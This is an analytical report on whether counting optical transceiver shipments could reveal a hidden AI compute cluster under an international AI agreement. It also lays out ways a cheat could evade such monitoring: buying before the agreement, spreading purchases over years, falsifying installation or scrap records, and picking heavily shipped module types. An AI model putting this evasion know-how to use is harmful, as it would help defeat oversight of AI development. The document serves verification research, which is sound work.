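Part of the industry did go through a correction, because customers who had overstocked during the pandemic for fear of shortages later cancelled orders. Sales of telecom equipment did not reach their low point until the third quarter of 2023, according to Cignal AI figures published by Converge Digest (2024). Sales of data-center optics, however, grew in every quarter of that year because AI clusters needed them. LightCounting had expected sales of Ethernet transceivers to fall, but Google and Nvidia bought enough to produce single-digit growth instead, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *LightCounting* (2024) recounts.

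LightCounting then forecast 40% growth for 2024. Sales doubled, according to Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030*.

| What analysts were forecasting | Forecast | Outcome or later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethernet transceiver sales in 2023 | Down 10% (LightCounting, April 2023) | Single-digit growth |
| Ethernet transceiver sales in 2024 | Up 40% (LightCounting, April 2024) | Up about 100% |
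| Modules of 400G and faster in 2025 | 31.9 million (TrendForce, February 2025) | Over 42 million (Cignal AI) |
| 1.6T modules in 2026 | Over 5 million (Cignal AI, January 2026) | Over 10 million (Cignal AI, June 2026) |

Analysts made the first two forecasts when a quarter of the forecast year had already passed. The third mixes two firms' counting methods, but those methods differ by about 14%, which can't explain an outcome 32% above the forecast.

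Cignal AI made the most striking forecasting miss, which is not in the table. In January 2026 it expected data-center optical revenue to grow by about 21% a year and reach nearly $30 billion in 2029. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.7 billion, or $30.8 billion at an annual rate, so the market reached the 2029 forecast about three years early.

All of these errors are underestimates. A monitor who had used such forecasts as a baseline would have seen an apparent surplus of modules every year since 2023, each time because legitimate companies were building more AI data centers than expected. A monitor with access to declared construction plans should do better than an outside analyst, but the companies changed their plans too. Cignal AI raised its forecasts in April 2026 because the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, had just raised their spending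 plans.

### Shortages

Since 2023, shipments have depended on manufacturing capacity as well as demand. The scarcest parts are lasers made from indium phosphide, a semiconductor that few companies can produce well. Manufacturers are also short of signal chips, which clean up the electrical signal inside a module. LightCounting believes Ethernet transceiver sales, which doubled in 2024, could have doubled again in 2025 if laser makers had more capacity.

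Predictions of when the shortage would end have been no more accurate than predictions of demand. In 2025 LightCounting expected laser shortages to limit growth until the end of 2026. Early in 2026 it expected them to ease by midyear. In April it cut its 2026 growth forecast from 82% to 65% because laser production could not keep up, according to nexusfinance. In August it was still describing severe shortages. Dell'Oro expects switches to stay in short supply for another one to two years.

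권 reports that customers of Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), an American supplier, want 20% to 40% more than it can deliver. One customer ordered more than $200 million of 1.6T modules, all for delivery in the fourth quarter of 2026, but AOI has enough parts to commit to only $70 million to $80 million. For this customer, counting orders instead of shipments would give a figure more than two and a half times as large.

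Large buyers have responded by reserving supplies far in advance. TrendForce reports that Nvidia reserved so much capacity at makers of one kind of laser that lead times now extend beyond 2027, leaving other buyers short. Google and Meta are also reserving laser capacity.

During a shortage, when factories sell everything they can make, a secret purchase doesn't raise total shipments, because its modules come out of another customer's allocation. A monitor who compared total shipments with a forecast would therefore miss the purchase, but one who tried to account for every module would still find some missing, and a legitimate customer would be complaining about a late delivery.

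The number of modules shipped also swings when buyers move to faster ones, because a switch needs only half as many 1.6T modules as 800G modules for the same capacity. Cignal AI forecasts over 10 million 1.6T modules for 2026, equal in capacity to over 20 million 800G modules. A monitor can adjust for this only if manufacturers report each speed separately.

### Goldman's extra 40 million modules

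In September 2026, after its analysts visited 15 Chinese optical companies, Goldman Sachs raised its forecasts of demand for modules of 800G and faster. It raised the 2027 forecast by 39%, to 144 million modules, and the 2028 forecast by 36%, to 171 million, according to 卜's article *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The old forecast for 2027 must have been about 104 million, so Goldman added 40 million modules. At four to six modules per GPU, these could connect 6.7 million to 10 million GPUs. If each GPU were as powerful as a GB300, this would be 17 million to 25 million H100e. This one revision therefore added enough modules for at least eleven projects the size of the secret one in Plan A.

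This conversion probably overestimates the number of GPUs. Goldman attributes the increase partly to more AI server racks and partly to new uses for optics. Builders are starting to use modules between separate sites and between closely linked accelerators, where copper has been the norm. Both uses would raise the number of modules per GPU, so a monitor's conversion factor could go out of date at the same time as the baseline.

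Shipments in 2027 may also be lower than 144 million, because the module makers that Goldman visited expect shortages of signal chips, lasers and circuit boards to limit shipments. Their own estimates of 2027 demand, made the year before, ranged from 130 million to 200 million.

Switches with built-in optics add to the uncertainty. Goldman expects shipments to rise from 10,000 in 2026 to 92,000 in 2027. At 64 ports each, 92,000 switches would replace almost 6 million plug-in modules. The forecast is also very uncertain, since most of those switches haven't been built yet.

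### Are customers ordering twice?

In a shortage, a customer who needs 100,000 modules may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers and cancel whichever order is slower. Customers may also take delivery early and store the modules. Both practices make demand look higher than it is, and orders fall sharply when supplies improve.

The suppliers who spoke to Goldman denied this, saying that customers are installing every module shipped today in a data center. Goldman took their answer as a sign that the industry was less likely to repeat the double ordering of the dot-com bubble. Executives at Ciena, which makes equipment for longer-distance networks, also saw no stockpiling, postponed deliveries or cancellations in their market, according to MarketBeat's *Ciena Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). One called the situation "quite the opposite" of the pandemic years.

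Suppliers can't see into all their customers' warehouses, and they benefit when investors believe this claim. The bigger problem is that the claim is about shipments, whereas double ordering shows up in orders. If every factory is behind on deliveries, customers might well install each module as soon as it arrives, even while the order books contain duplicates that will never ship.

LightCounting is less confident than the suppliers. Early in 2026 it warned that "demand tends to drop when shortages go away" and thought the market might have a flat quarter or two late in the year. It thinks a correction often restores the balance between supply and demand, though its own forecast assumes a soft landing. The shortage has lasted longer than it expected, so its warning is still untested.

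Conditions are right for double ordering. Cloud companies now deal with five to seven suppliers, and each supplier sees only its own orders. Exhibitors at a Shenzhen trade fair in September 2026 said that customers had booked some products into 2027 and that some were trying to reserve capacity even further ahead (李, 2026, *直击光博会：产业链喊“缺货”，1.6T光模块加速放量*). Long-term contracts reduce the risk somewhat, because customers can't easily walk away from them, but they don't cover everything a customer talks about buying. AOI's multi-year deal with a hyperscaler commits the customer to $2.2 billion of purchases, against a forecast of $10 billion (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *AOI's Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*).

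On balance, the evidence suggests that there is little stockpiling of finished modules today, but the amount of double ordering is unknown. This is fairly good news for anyone monitoring shipments, though it could change quickly. At the pace of early 2026, four weeks of extra stock would be about 6 million modules. If buyers built up that much stock once supplies improved, shipments would exceed installations by the same amount even if no one were cheating.

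### American restrictions on Chinese modules

Government policy can also change shipment numbers. 권 reports that in August 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering a ban on imports of new Chinese optical components for data centers. The stated aims were to protect AI infrastructure and counter Chinese cyber threats. A ban could have been very disruptive, because Chinese companies made more than half of the transceivers shipped worldwide in 2025, and Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 in the United States. Fabrinet's chief executive saw an opportunity for his own company but still worried that cutting off Chinese supplies all at once would harm the whole industry.

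The FCC had decided by 11 September, when Wallstreetcn, which published 卜's article, asked in a headline whether Chinese module makers could now breathe a sigh of relief. This suggests the decision was milder than they had feared, although a headline is weak evidence about the terms.

There is no clear sign that the decision affected orders. Exhibitors at the Shenzhen fair that same week were complaining about shortages and full order books, not lost American customers. Cignal AI's latest published figures cover the second quarter, so they are too early to show an effect. Some production was already moving for other reasons. In May, TrendForce described how American suppliers were expanding through contractors in Southeast Asia, partly to depend less on China, and the companies that Goldman visited said customers want factories in more than one place.

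A move like this can complicate monitoring even if the world total doesn't change. Imports from China would fall and imports from Thailand or Vietnam would rise, so anyone using regional customs records would need a new baseline for each route. Honest companies also have a reason to buy early if they think a ban is coming, which produces a surge followed by a gap.

### Why the swings don't average out

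A few hyperscalers buy a large share of transceiver modules and tend to change their plans in the same direction, so when one buys more or less than expected, the others often do the same. These deviations would mostly cancel out if thousands of companies each bought a few modules and planned independently.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are *N* buyers of equal size, each one's purchases typically differ from the forecast by a fraction *s*, and the correlation between any two buyers' surprises is *r*. The typical error in the total is then

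error in total = *s* × √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*).

If *s* is 20%, the total would typically be off by 0.6% with 1,000 independent buyers and by 9% with five. If the five were strongly correlated, with *r* at 0.8, the error would be 18%, almost as large as for a single buyer. Adding more buyers would hardly help, since even 1,000 with the same correlation would leave an error of 18%.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but recent spending suggests that the true correlation is high. Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025, and Oracle planned to double its spending. Microsoft's capital spending rose by 89% in the last quarter of 2025 and Amazon's by 73% in the second quarter of 2026, each compared with a year earlier. These companies compete for the same customers, buy many of the same chips and wait for the same lasers, so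 their plans are probably related. They do sometimes diverge, as in 2022, when Meta sharply increased its use of optics while shortages were holding back deliveries to Amazon.

A single company's indecision about spending can be large enough to matter. Meta's spending range for 2026 was $20 billion wide, presumably because the company hadn't decided how much to spend, not because it was hiding anything. If optics make up 3.1% of spending, as LightCounting estimates for the largest cloud companies, that range amounts to a difference of $620 million in optics, or about 1.4 million modules at $450 each.

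Collecting data for a year instead of a quarter reduces the error very little either, because a change of plan usually lasts for several quarters. A new data center takes deliveries over many months, and customers have reserved modules and lasers years ahead. Suppose the error in each quarter is 10% of shipments. If the quarters were independent, their errors would partly offset each other, and the error for a full year would be 5%. If each quarter's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation falls by the same factor for each additional quarter between them, the error for the year is 8.8%.

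## The smallest cluster that would show in the totals

A secret purchase adds to the number of modules that a monitor can't explain, but so does any mistake in the records or the forecast. To stand out, the purchase has to be several times larger than the typical mistake. The exact multiple depends on the detection probability and false-alarm rate the monitor chooses.

### From an error to a number of GPUs

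Suppose manufacturers ship 80 million modules a year, roughly the pace of early 2026, and the monitor's estimate of unexplained modules has a standard deviation of 1% of shipments, or 800,000 modules. In a year when no modules go to a hidden cluster, the correct figure is zero, but the estimate will usually be somewhat above or below that. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate will be more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero in 5% of such years. A monitor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 800,000, or about 1.3 million unexplained modules.

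If a cheat buys exactly that many, the whole bell curve moves up until its middle sits on the alarm line, and the monitor catches the cheat only half the time. For a 95% chance, the middle has to be another 1.645 typical errors above the line. The purchase then has to be 3.29 × 800,000, or about 2.6 million modules, which would connect about 440,000 GPUs at six modules each. In general,

smallest detectable cluster = 3.29 × relative error × yearly shipments ÷ modules per accelerator.

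The table below is an illustration for 80 million modules a year. The last column is for a network that uses as few modules as Google's.

| Typical error in the yearly total | Modules in the smallest detectable purchase | GPUs at 6 modules each | GPUs at 4 modules each | Accelerators at 1.5 modules each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 53 million | 8.8 million | 13 million | 35 million |
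| 5% | 13 million | 2.2 million | 3.3 million | 8.8 million |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 440,000 | 660,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 260,000 | 44,000 | 66,000 | 175,000 |

If each GPU is as powerful as a GB300, 440,000 of them come to 1.1 million H100e, a little less than the median secret project in Plan A.

The monitor can choose different standards. Accepting a 50% chance of detection would halve every number in the table. Allowing a false alarm only once in a thousand years, instead of once in twenty, would raise the 440,000-GPU threshold to about 630,000. If the relative error stays the same, the threshold also grows with the market. At the 144 million modules that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027, a 1% error would hide up to 790,000 GPUs.

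A worldwide total includes every hidden purchase, wherever the modules go. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the pessimistic assumption that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Splitting a project this way wouldn't remove its modules from the total, although smaller sites need fewer layers of switches and so fewer modules per GPU. However, fifty small smugglers could set off the same alarm as one large project.

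The factor of 3.29 also depends on the errors having the same spread whether or not anyone is cheating. That assumption is reasonable if a cheater only buys modules. If the cheater also falsifies records, the false entries reduce the unexplained difference, so the true threshold is higher than the formula gives.

### Comparing shipments with a forecast

The simplest baseline is a market forecast. The monitor predicts how many modules honest customers will buy and treats any excess as suspicious.

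Assuming a typical forecast error of 20%, the smallest detectable cluster would have 8.8 million GPUs, more than 40% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. That assumption is optimistic, since shipments in 2025 were 32% above one forecast made that February.

The Plan A project would need about 3.6 million modules at six per GPU. If its owner bought them all in one year, a monitor with a 20% error would have about an 8% chance of raising an alarm, only slightly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm in a year without cheating. Declared construction plans might let the monitor reduce its error to 5%, which would raise the chance of detection to 23%.

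Forecasts have also been wrong in the same direction for several years, which violates the assumption that errors centre on zero. Suppose the typical error is 5%, but the forecast is also 10% too low because cloud companies have just raised their spending again. The alarm would then sound in 64% of years with no hidden cluster. The monitor could raise the baseline, but legitimate demand might then fall below the forecast and conceal a hidden cluster's purchases.

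### Balancing shipments against installations

Under an agreement, a monitor wouldn't have to predict demand at all. Manufacturers would declare what they shipped, operators would declare what they installed, and the monitor would check whether the numbers match. Over a year,

unexplained difference = modules shipped − newly installed − scrapped − added to stocks and spares − added to goods in transit.

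A boom in AI spending raises shipments and installations together, so it leaves the difference unchanged. Only mistakes and omissions in the declarations matter. Nobody has published such a balance for transceivers, so the error sizes in the following table are assumptions chosen to show how the errors combine.

| Part of the balance | How an error arises | Assumed typical error, in modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
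| Shipments | A small manufacturer doesn't report, or a contract manufacturer and the brand it works for both report the same module | 400,000 |
| Installations | An operator counts ports or purchase orders instead of modules | 400,000 |
| Stocks and spares | Manufacturers, distributors, builders and operators all keep modules, and some keep poor records | 400,000 |
| Failures and scrap | A manufacturer repairs a failed module and ships it again as a replacement | 240,000 |
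| Resale and goods in transit | A seller records a departure, but the buyer records the arrival much later or not at all | 240,000 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. That comes to about 770,000 modules, just under 1% of shipments, which puts the threshold at about 420,000 GPUs. Eliminating the two smallest errors would lower the threshold by only 10%, because the combined error depends mostly on the largest ones.

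The monitor has to estimate even the small entries carefully. At 80 million modules a year, manufacturers ship about 220,000 a day. If the average time between shipment and installation lengthens by one day during the year and the monitor doesn't notice, 220,000 modules will seem to be missing. That is close to 263,000, the number that would have to be missing for a monitor with a 0.1% error to detect a cluster.

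The installation figures are easier to collect because a few companies own most of the computing power. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But if their declarations were accurate to 0.1% and everyone else's only to 3%, the error in the total would be about 0.9%, nearly all of it from the smaller owners.

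The nearest thing to a real balance today is the public accounting of AI chips, in which Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips, or 22% of the total, to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 1.12 million of these are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments with access to company records would do much better, but they would have to reduce the untraced share by a factor of more than 20 to reach 1%.

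#### False entries

A cheat could also make the totals balance by overstating how many modules a declared cluster uses. Suppose an operator declares a legitimate cluster of one million GPUs with six modules per GPU, but builds it with four. This frees 2 million modules, enough for a hidden cluster of 500,000 GPUs. Both designs are normal, so the declaration wouldn't look odd. An inspector would have to visit the site and count the modules. There are not very many large sites to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

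An operator can also easily falsify scrap records by reporting a working module as broken. The monitor could count every module as working until someone has witnessed its destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors check sales records by examining limited samples instead of complete files, which companies would find easier to accept.

Manufacturers can lie too. If a government told its module makers to leave 3.6 million modules out of their reports, no difference would appear in the balance. The monitor's best protection would be to audit parts suppliers. 卜 reports, for example, that one Chinese company, Dongshan Precision, has secured 10 million signal chips for 2027. A supplier's record of such a sale would limit how many modules using those chips the company could leave unreported.

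### How accurate the balance must be

The Plan A range for a secret project is a share of the world's computing power, so it suggests a quick way to estimate the accuracy that a balance needs. The argument has four premises:

1. The project has between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.
2. Its owner needs about as many modules per H100e as everyone else.
3. Nearly all the modules in the total go to AI clusters.
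4. The owner buys modules over the same period as everyone else.

If all four are true, the project accounts for 0.1% to 1.4% of module purchases. To detect a share that small with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the balance must have a typical error no larger than the share divided by 3.29. That limit is 0.03% to 0.43% of purchases, or 24,000 to 340,000 modules in a market of 80 million.

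The range in the first premise is the AI Futures Project's judgment and nobody has tested it, but it isn't unreasonably high. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's computing power, more than double the top of the range. Those chips went to many buyers over several years, but a state that organized the smuggling could presumably collect a good part of them.

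The number of modules per H100e varies a lot between owners. Analysts' figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 69 million modules of 400G or faster from 2023 to 2025. Dividing by Epoch AI's 20.2 million chips gives about 3.4 modules per chip. This is a crude average, since the two counts may not cover exactly the same period and some of the modules went to ordinary data centers. An owner who used six modules per GPU would buy almost twice the average, and one who used 1.5 would buy less than half of it. If the hidden accelerators are older and half as powerful as the ones everyone else is buying, their owner needs twice as many modules for the same computing power.

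Ordinary data centers also buy optical modules, which lowers the project's share of the total. If they buy a quarter of the modules, a project with 1% of AI computing power would buy only about 0.75% of all modules, other things being equal. A balance that covered only AI clusters would avoid this, but the same module fits both uses, so the monitor would have to trust what buyers say they use the modules for.

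The premise about timing is the weakest, and correcting it helps the monitor. Plan A's percentages are shares of all the computing power that exists when the agreement begins, which took years to accumulate, whereas shipments are counted by year. If the world's computing power doubles in a year, half of it is new. If a project connected all its accelerators in that year, its share of the year's purchases would be about twice its share of all computing power. If the agreement slowed growth to 20% a year, only a sixth would be new, and the project's share of purchases would be about six times its share of the total.

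Counting modules avoids this confusion between stock and purchases. For example, Plan A's world has 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and Goldman forecasts shipments of 171 million modules in 2028. A project with 0.1% to 1.4% of the computing power would have 80,000 to 1.1 million GPUs, if each is worth 2.5 H100e. At six modules per GPU, it would need 480,000 to 6.7 million modules, or 0.3% to 3.9% of a year's shipments. The balance would then need a typical error of 0.09% to 1.2%, about three times as large as the share argument allows. With 1.5 modules per GPU, the typical error would have to be 0.02% to 0.3%.

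Detection is therefore somewhat easier than the share argument implies if the cheat builds a standard Nvidia network and buys all the parts in one year. If the cheat uses fewer modules, detection is about as hard as the argument implies, or harder. In either case, a market forecast is useless, and a balance with an error of 1% would find only the largest projects.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with almost the same numbers. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The operator compares the amount of plutonium that went in with the amount that came out or is still in the plant, and inspectors check the result. They call any shortfall "material unaccounted for".

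*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits a 1990 critique of this system by Marvin Miller of MIT. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. At Japan's large Rokkasho plant, then still planned, that would be about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through in a year, while measurement errors at such plants were around 1%. The IAEA calculated the smallest loss its inspectors could realistically detect with the same formula used for transceivers, including the factor of 3.29. For Rokkasho, with one full inventory a year, Miller calculated 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the goal.

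The error grows with the amount of material. At a plant a tenth the size, with equally good instruments, the threshold would be about 25 kilograms. The same problem arises in monitoring transceivers as the market grows. With the same method, the smallest detectable cluster will be four times as large when manufacturers ship 80 million modules a year as when they ship 20 million.

Several plants later reported shortfalls that took years to explain. At a Japanese fuel factory, 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator's instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out a diversion and asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment,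 and in 1996 announced that the shortfall was below 10 kilograms.

In 2003 Japan admitted that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed since 1977. A few months later it attributed most of this to waste, radioactive decay and metal scraps, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely.

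Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a critic of the plutonium industry, so these are presumably among the worst cases. None involved a proven diversion, but they show that an honest operator can spend years unable to prove that nothing is missing. An alarm about 2 million transceiver modules would start a similar argument involving many more companies.

#### Cameras, seals and doors

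Defenders of nuclear inspections reply that inspectors don't have to rely on accounting alone. The IAEA's standard agreements make accounting the fundamental measure but add containment and surveillance, which in practice means walls, seals and cameras. A plutonium plant has few exits. If inspectors can watch all of them, a thief has to get past the cameras as well as the accounts, so it matters less that the accounts alone could miss a loss of up to 246 kilograms.

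This is a good reply for a single building if the cameras work. In 2005, the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months and had spilled a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The safety instruments, several of which were faulty, had missed the leak. The accounting staff gave the first warning about eight months after it began, when they noticed that too little material was arriving.

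The reply doesn't transfer well to transceivers. Modules leave many factories, pass through warehouses in several countries and end up with thousands of customers, which is too many places to monitor with cameras. Seals and cameras at the factories and the largest declared data centers would make false shipment and installation figures harder to maintain, but they wouldn't help with modules in between.

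One large advantage of transceivers over plutonium is that people can count them. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or a powder, and no instrument measures it perfectly. A transceiver module is a single object with a serial number, so a perfect count is possible in principle. The errors come from people who don't report, report late or use different definitions, and chemical weapons inspectors have much more experience with such errors.

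### When importers and exporters disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare their yearly imports and exports of certain chemicals that have legitimate uses but could also help make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. If the two differ by more than a set amount, or one country declares nothing, the OPCW records a discrepancy.

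Countries declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them, or 70%, had discrepancies, according to the OPCW (2025). The discrepancies involved 89 countries. The figures for 2019 were almost identical, at 581 of 817, and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes the rates in earlier declarations as consistent with the 2019 rate. The convention has been in force since 1997, so inexperience can't be the main reason for the discrepancies.

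Most known causes are mundane. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing errors, litres entered as kilograms, and kilograms entered as tonnes. Some officials read "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes and others as one and a half. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Exporters sometimes name a country that the goods only passed through, and a government may not know about goods that enter its own free ports. The guidance also has a category for countries that have checked their figures, found nothing wrong and still can't explain the gap.

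In one of the OPCW's worked examples, country A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a chemical to country B, which declares imports of only 20. Country A then finds that it had entered 20 tonnes of a different chemical under the wrong name. Correcting the mistake reduces the gap from 35 tonnes to 15. The OPCW no longer counts the gap as a discrepancy because it is below the 30-tonne threshold for this chemical, even though the 15 tonnes are still unexplained.

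A transceiver balance would have similar problems. A clerk could enter a two-port module as two modules, or an 800G module as a 400G one, and modules that cross a border in late December would be missing from the balance on 31 December. Many transceivers also pass through contract manufacturers and free trade zones in Southeast Asia, where an exporter might name the wrong destination.

The 70% rate counts transfers instead of tonnes, and errors in opposite directions may cancel in a total, so the world total for these chemicals isn't necessarily off by 70%. The OPCW also relies on governments to collect figures from their own companies, whereas module makers could report serial numbers directly. Still, 807 large transfers a year is tiny beside the trade in transceivers, and governments have failed to make most of those transfers match. Expecting an error of 0.1% in the first years of an agreement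 would be optimistic.

### Counting one country or one product

The threshold is proportional to the number of modules counted, so a monitor can lower it by counting one country's modules instead of the world's. The companies that Goldman visited expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules. For a national market of that size, a 1% error gives a threshold of 3.29 × 0.01 × 50 million ÷ 6, or about 270,000 GPUs, compared with 440,000 for a world total of 80 million.

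However, a national balance needs import and export figures, which cancel out in a world total. If those figures raise the relative error from 1% to 1.6%, the national balance loses its advantage over the world total. The chemical declarations suggest that this could easily happen.

The monitor also can't be sure which country the cheat will buy in. Checking 20 national markets separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 64% of years without cheating. To cut that to 5%, the monitor would have to set each alarm higher, which would raise the threshold for the 50-million-module market from 270,000 to about 370,000 GPUs. A national count makes most sense when the monitor already has reason to suspect a particular country. It also shows where to look next, which a world total can't do.

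Counting a single type of module is sometimes more promising. Cignal AI expects manufacturers to ship over 10 million 1.6T modules in 2026. A three-layer network with 1.6T modules in its switches needs 2.5 of them per GPU, so a 1% error would give a threshold of about 130,000 GPUs. A cheat who knew this would buy 800G modules instead, because many more of them are shipped and a hidden purchase would be harder to detect.

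That choice gets harder over time. Data-center modules now have a product cycle of one to two years, compared with five for telecom equipment, according to 卜. Someone who connects old accelerators several years into an agreement may need a type of module that few others still buy. If legitimate purchases of that type had fallen to 5 million a year, a 1% error would give a threshold of about 27,000 GPUs at six modules each. But repairs and spare parts for older clusters would then be a large part of the market, and they are difficult to check.

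Counting only the modules for network cards would shrink the market being measured, but each GPU would also add fewer modules to it. Cisco's design uses exactly one such module per GPU. With a 1% error, the threshold would be about 260,000 GPUs if customers bought 8 million of these modules a year, and about 430,000 if they bought 13 million, which is no better than counting everything. The main benefit is that the monitor could leave out modules for switches and ordinary data centers.

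### Counting for longer

A monitor could also wait and add up several quarters of data, so that random errors cancel. How well this works depends on the type of error.

Errors in stocks and goods in transit matter less over longer periods, because a module on a ship at the end of one quarter will appear in the next quarter's installations. An undetected one-day delay affects about 220,000 modules however long the period is, which is 1.1% of a quarter's shipments, 0.3% of a year's and less than 0.1% of four years'.

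Other errors accumulate. If a small manufacturer never reports, its modules will be missing every quarter, and the relative error will be the same after four years as after one. The monitor could expect a constant gap and look only for changes in it, which works unless the cheat was already buying when the monitor first measured the gap.

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A monitor who tests every quarter with a 5% false-alarm rate will get at least one false alarm in 19% of years with no hidden cluster. The monitor would do better to keep a running total and set the alarm threshold for the whole period, or to treat a quarterly alarm as a reason to ask questions and wait for another quarter's data.

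### Buying early and buying slowly

A cheat can avoid the yearly balance by buying the modules before the agreement begins. Plan A's estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year in advance, and the people diverting them could order the modules at the same time. Buying 3.6 million modules at $450 to $1,000 each would cost $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion. The short product cycle would hardly matter, because old modules still work with the accelerators they were made for.

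The Chinese company Huawei has already collected restricted components on this scale. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, it used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips, in violation of American export controls. Transceivers would be easier to collect, since a buyer could order most of them openly.

To find such a stockpile, a monitor would have to reconstruct the market from before the agreement. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to obtain several years of past sales records for AI chips, and inspectors could request the same for modules. But the reconstruction would have to cover every module that manufacturers had shipped, or about 150 million since 2023 if the agreement began at the end of 2026. Even with a 1% error, which would be remarkably low for records that nobody kept for this purpose, the smallest detectable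 cluster would have about 820,000 GPUs.

The other way to avoid detection is to buy slowly. In the earlier illustration, the owner of the Plan A project buys 3.6 million modules in one year. With 80 million shipments and a 1% error, the monitor would almost certainly notice. Suppose the owner spreads the same purchase over four years and the monitor adds up all four. If the errors in different years are independent, the chance of detection falls to 73%. If the same error recurs every year, it falls to 30%.

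Waiting for more data lets the monitor detect a lower rate of buying, but it also increases the total number of GPUs that can be bought undetected. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable cluster rises from 440,000 GPUs for a one-year purchase to 880,000 for a four-year purchase if the errors are independent from year to year, and to about 1.8 million if they are persistent. Only errors in stocks and transit do not raise this threshold as the purchase period lengthens.

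A cheat who buys networking equipment slowly loses time, because most of the accelerators sit unconnected or work in smaller groups in the first years, while they become outdated. This delay may be tolerable in Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A three-year delay would be a serious setback on that schedule, but it wouldn't make the project pointless. It would also leave three more years to find the project by other methods, such as informants and inspections.

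## Whether a hidden cluster's orders would look unusual

A cheat who buys slowly can keep its purchases from standing out in the world total, but each purchase still has a buyer, a date and a destination. A monitor who can see those details can check whether 600,000 modules are a lot for that buyer, and whether the buyer has declared a cluster that needs them.

### One purchase at five levels of detail

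Suppose someone building a hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs buys six 800G modules for each GPU, or 600,000 in total. At $450 to $1,000 each, the modules cost $270 million to $600 million. The following table illustrates how large that purchase looks at each level of detail in the order data, assuming the buyer gets everything from one manufacturer in one quarter.

| What the monitor can see | Normal quantity | Size of the hidden purchase in comparison |
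| --- | --- | --- |
| World shipments in a year | 80 million modules | 0.75% |
| World shipments in a quarter | 20 million | 3% |
| Innolight's shipments in a quarter | about 6.4 million | 9% |
| A year's purchases by Innolight's largest customer | about 3 million | 20% |
| A year's purchases by a company that connects 10,000 GPUs a year | 60,000 | 10 times as large |
| One order of $71 million | 71,000–158,000 | 4 to 8 times as large |

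The Innolight figures are revenue divided by $450 per module. The company had sales of $2.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026). Its largest customer in 2025 spent 9.2 billion yuan, or about $1.3 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *Zhongji Xuchuang (03308) will sell 54.5 million shares globally* (2026). A hyperscaler placed the $71 million order with the American supplier AOI.

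Whether the purchase would look unusual depends on how it compares with normal variation. A 1% error in the yearly world total is 800,000 modules, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would notice the purchase only about 19% of the time. Checking the spending of Innolight's largest customer wouldn't help much more. The top customer's spending rose by 40% in 2024 and 69% in 2025 (it may not have been the same company each year), so another 20% could pass as ordinary growth.

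The smaller company is different. If it usually buys 60,000 modules a year and suddenly orders 600,000, no plausible forecasting error explains the order.

A buyer's past orders can still mislead a monitor. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, opened an AI data center in February 2026, sold the capacity of all its 10,000 GPUs, and by August was considering another 20,000, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. An order of 120,000 modules for that expansion would be legitimate, even though it would be twice as large as anything the first site needed. The monitor would do better to compare each order with declared construction plans instead, and to treat it as suspicious if no declared cluster needs it.

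### The name on the invoice

For that comparison the monitor needs to know who will use the modules, and the manufacturer's invoice doesn't always name them.

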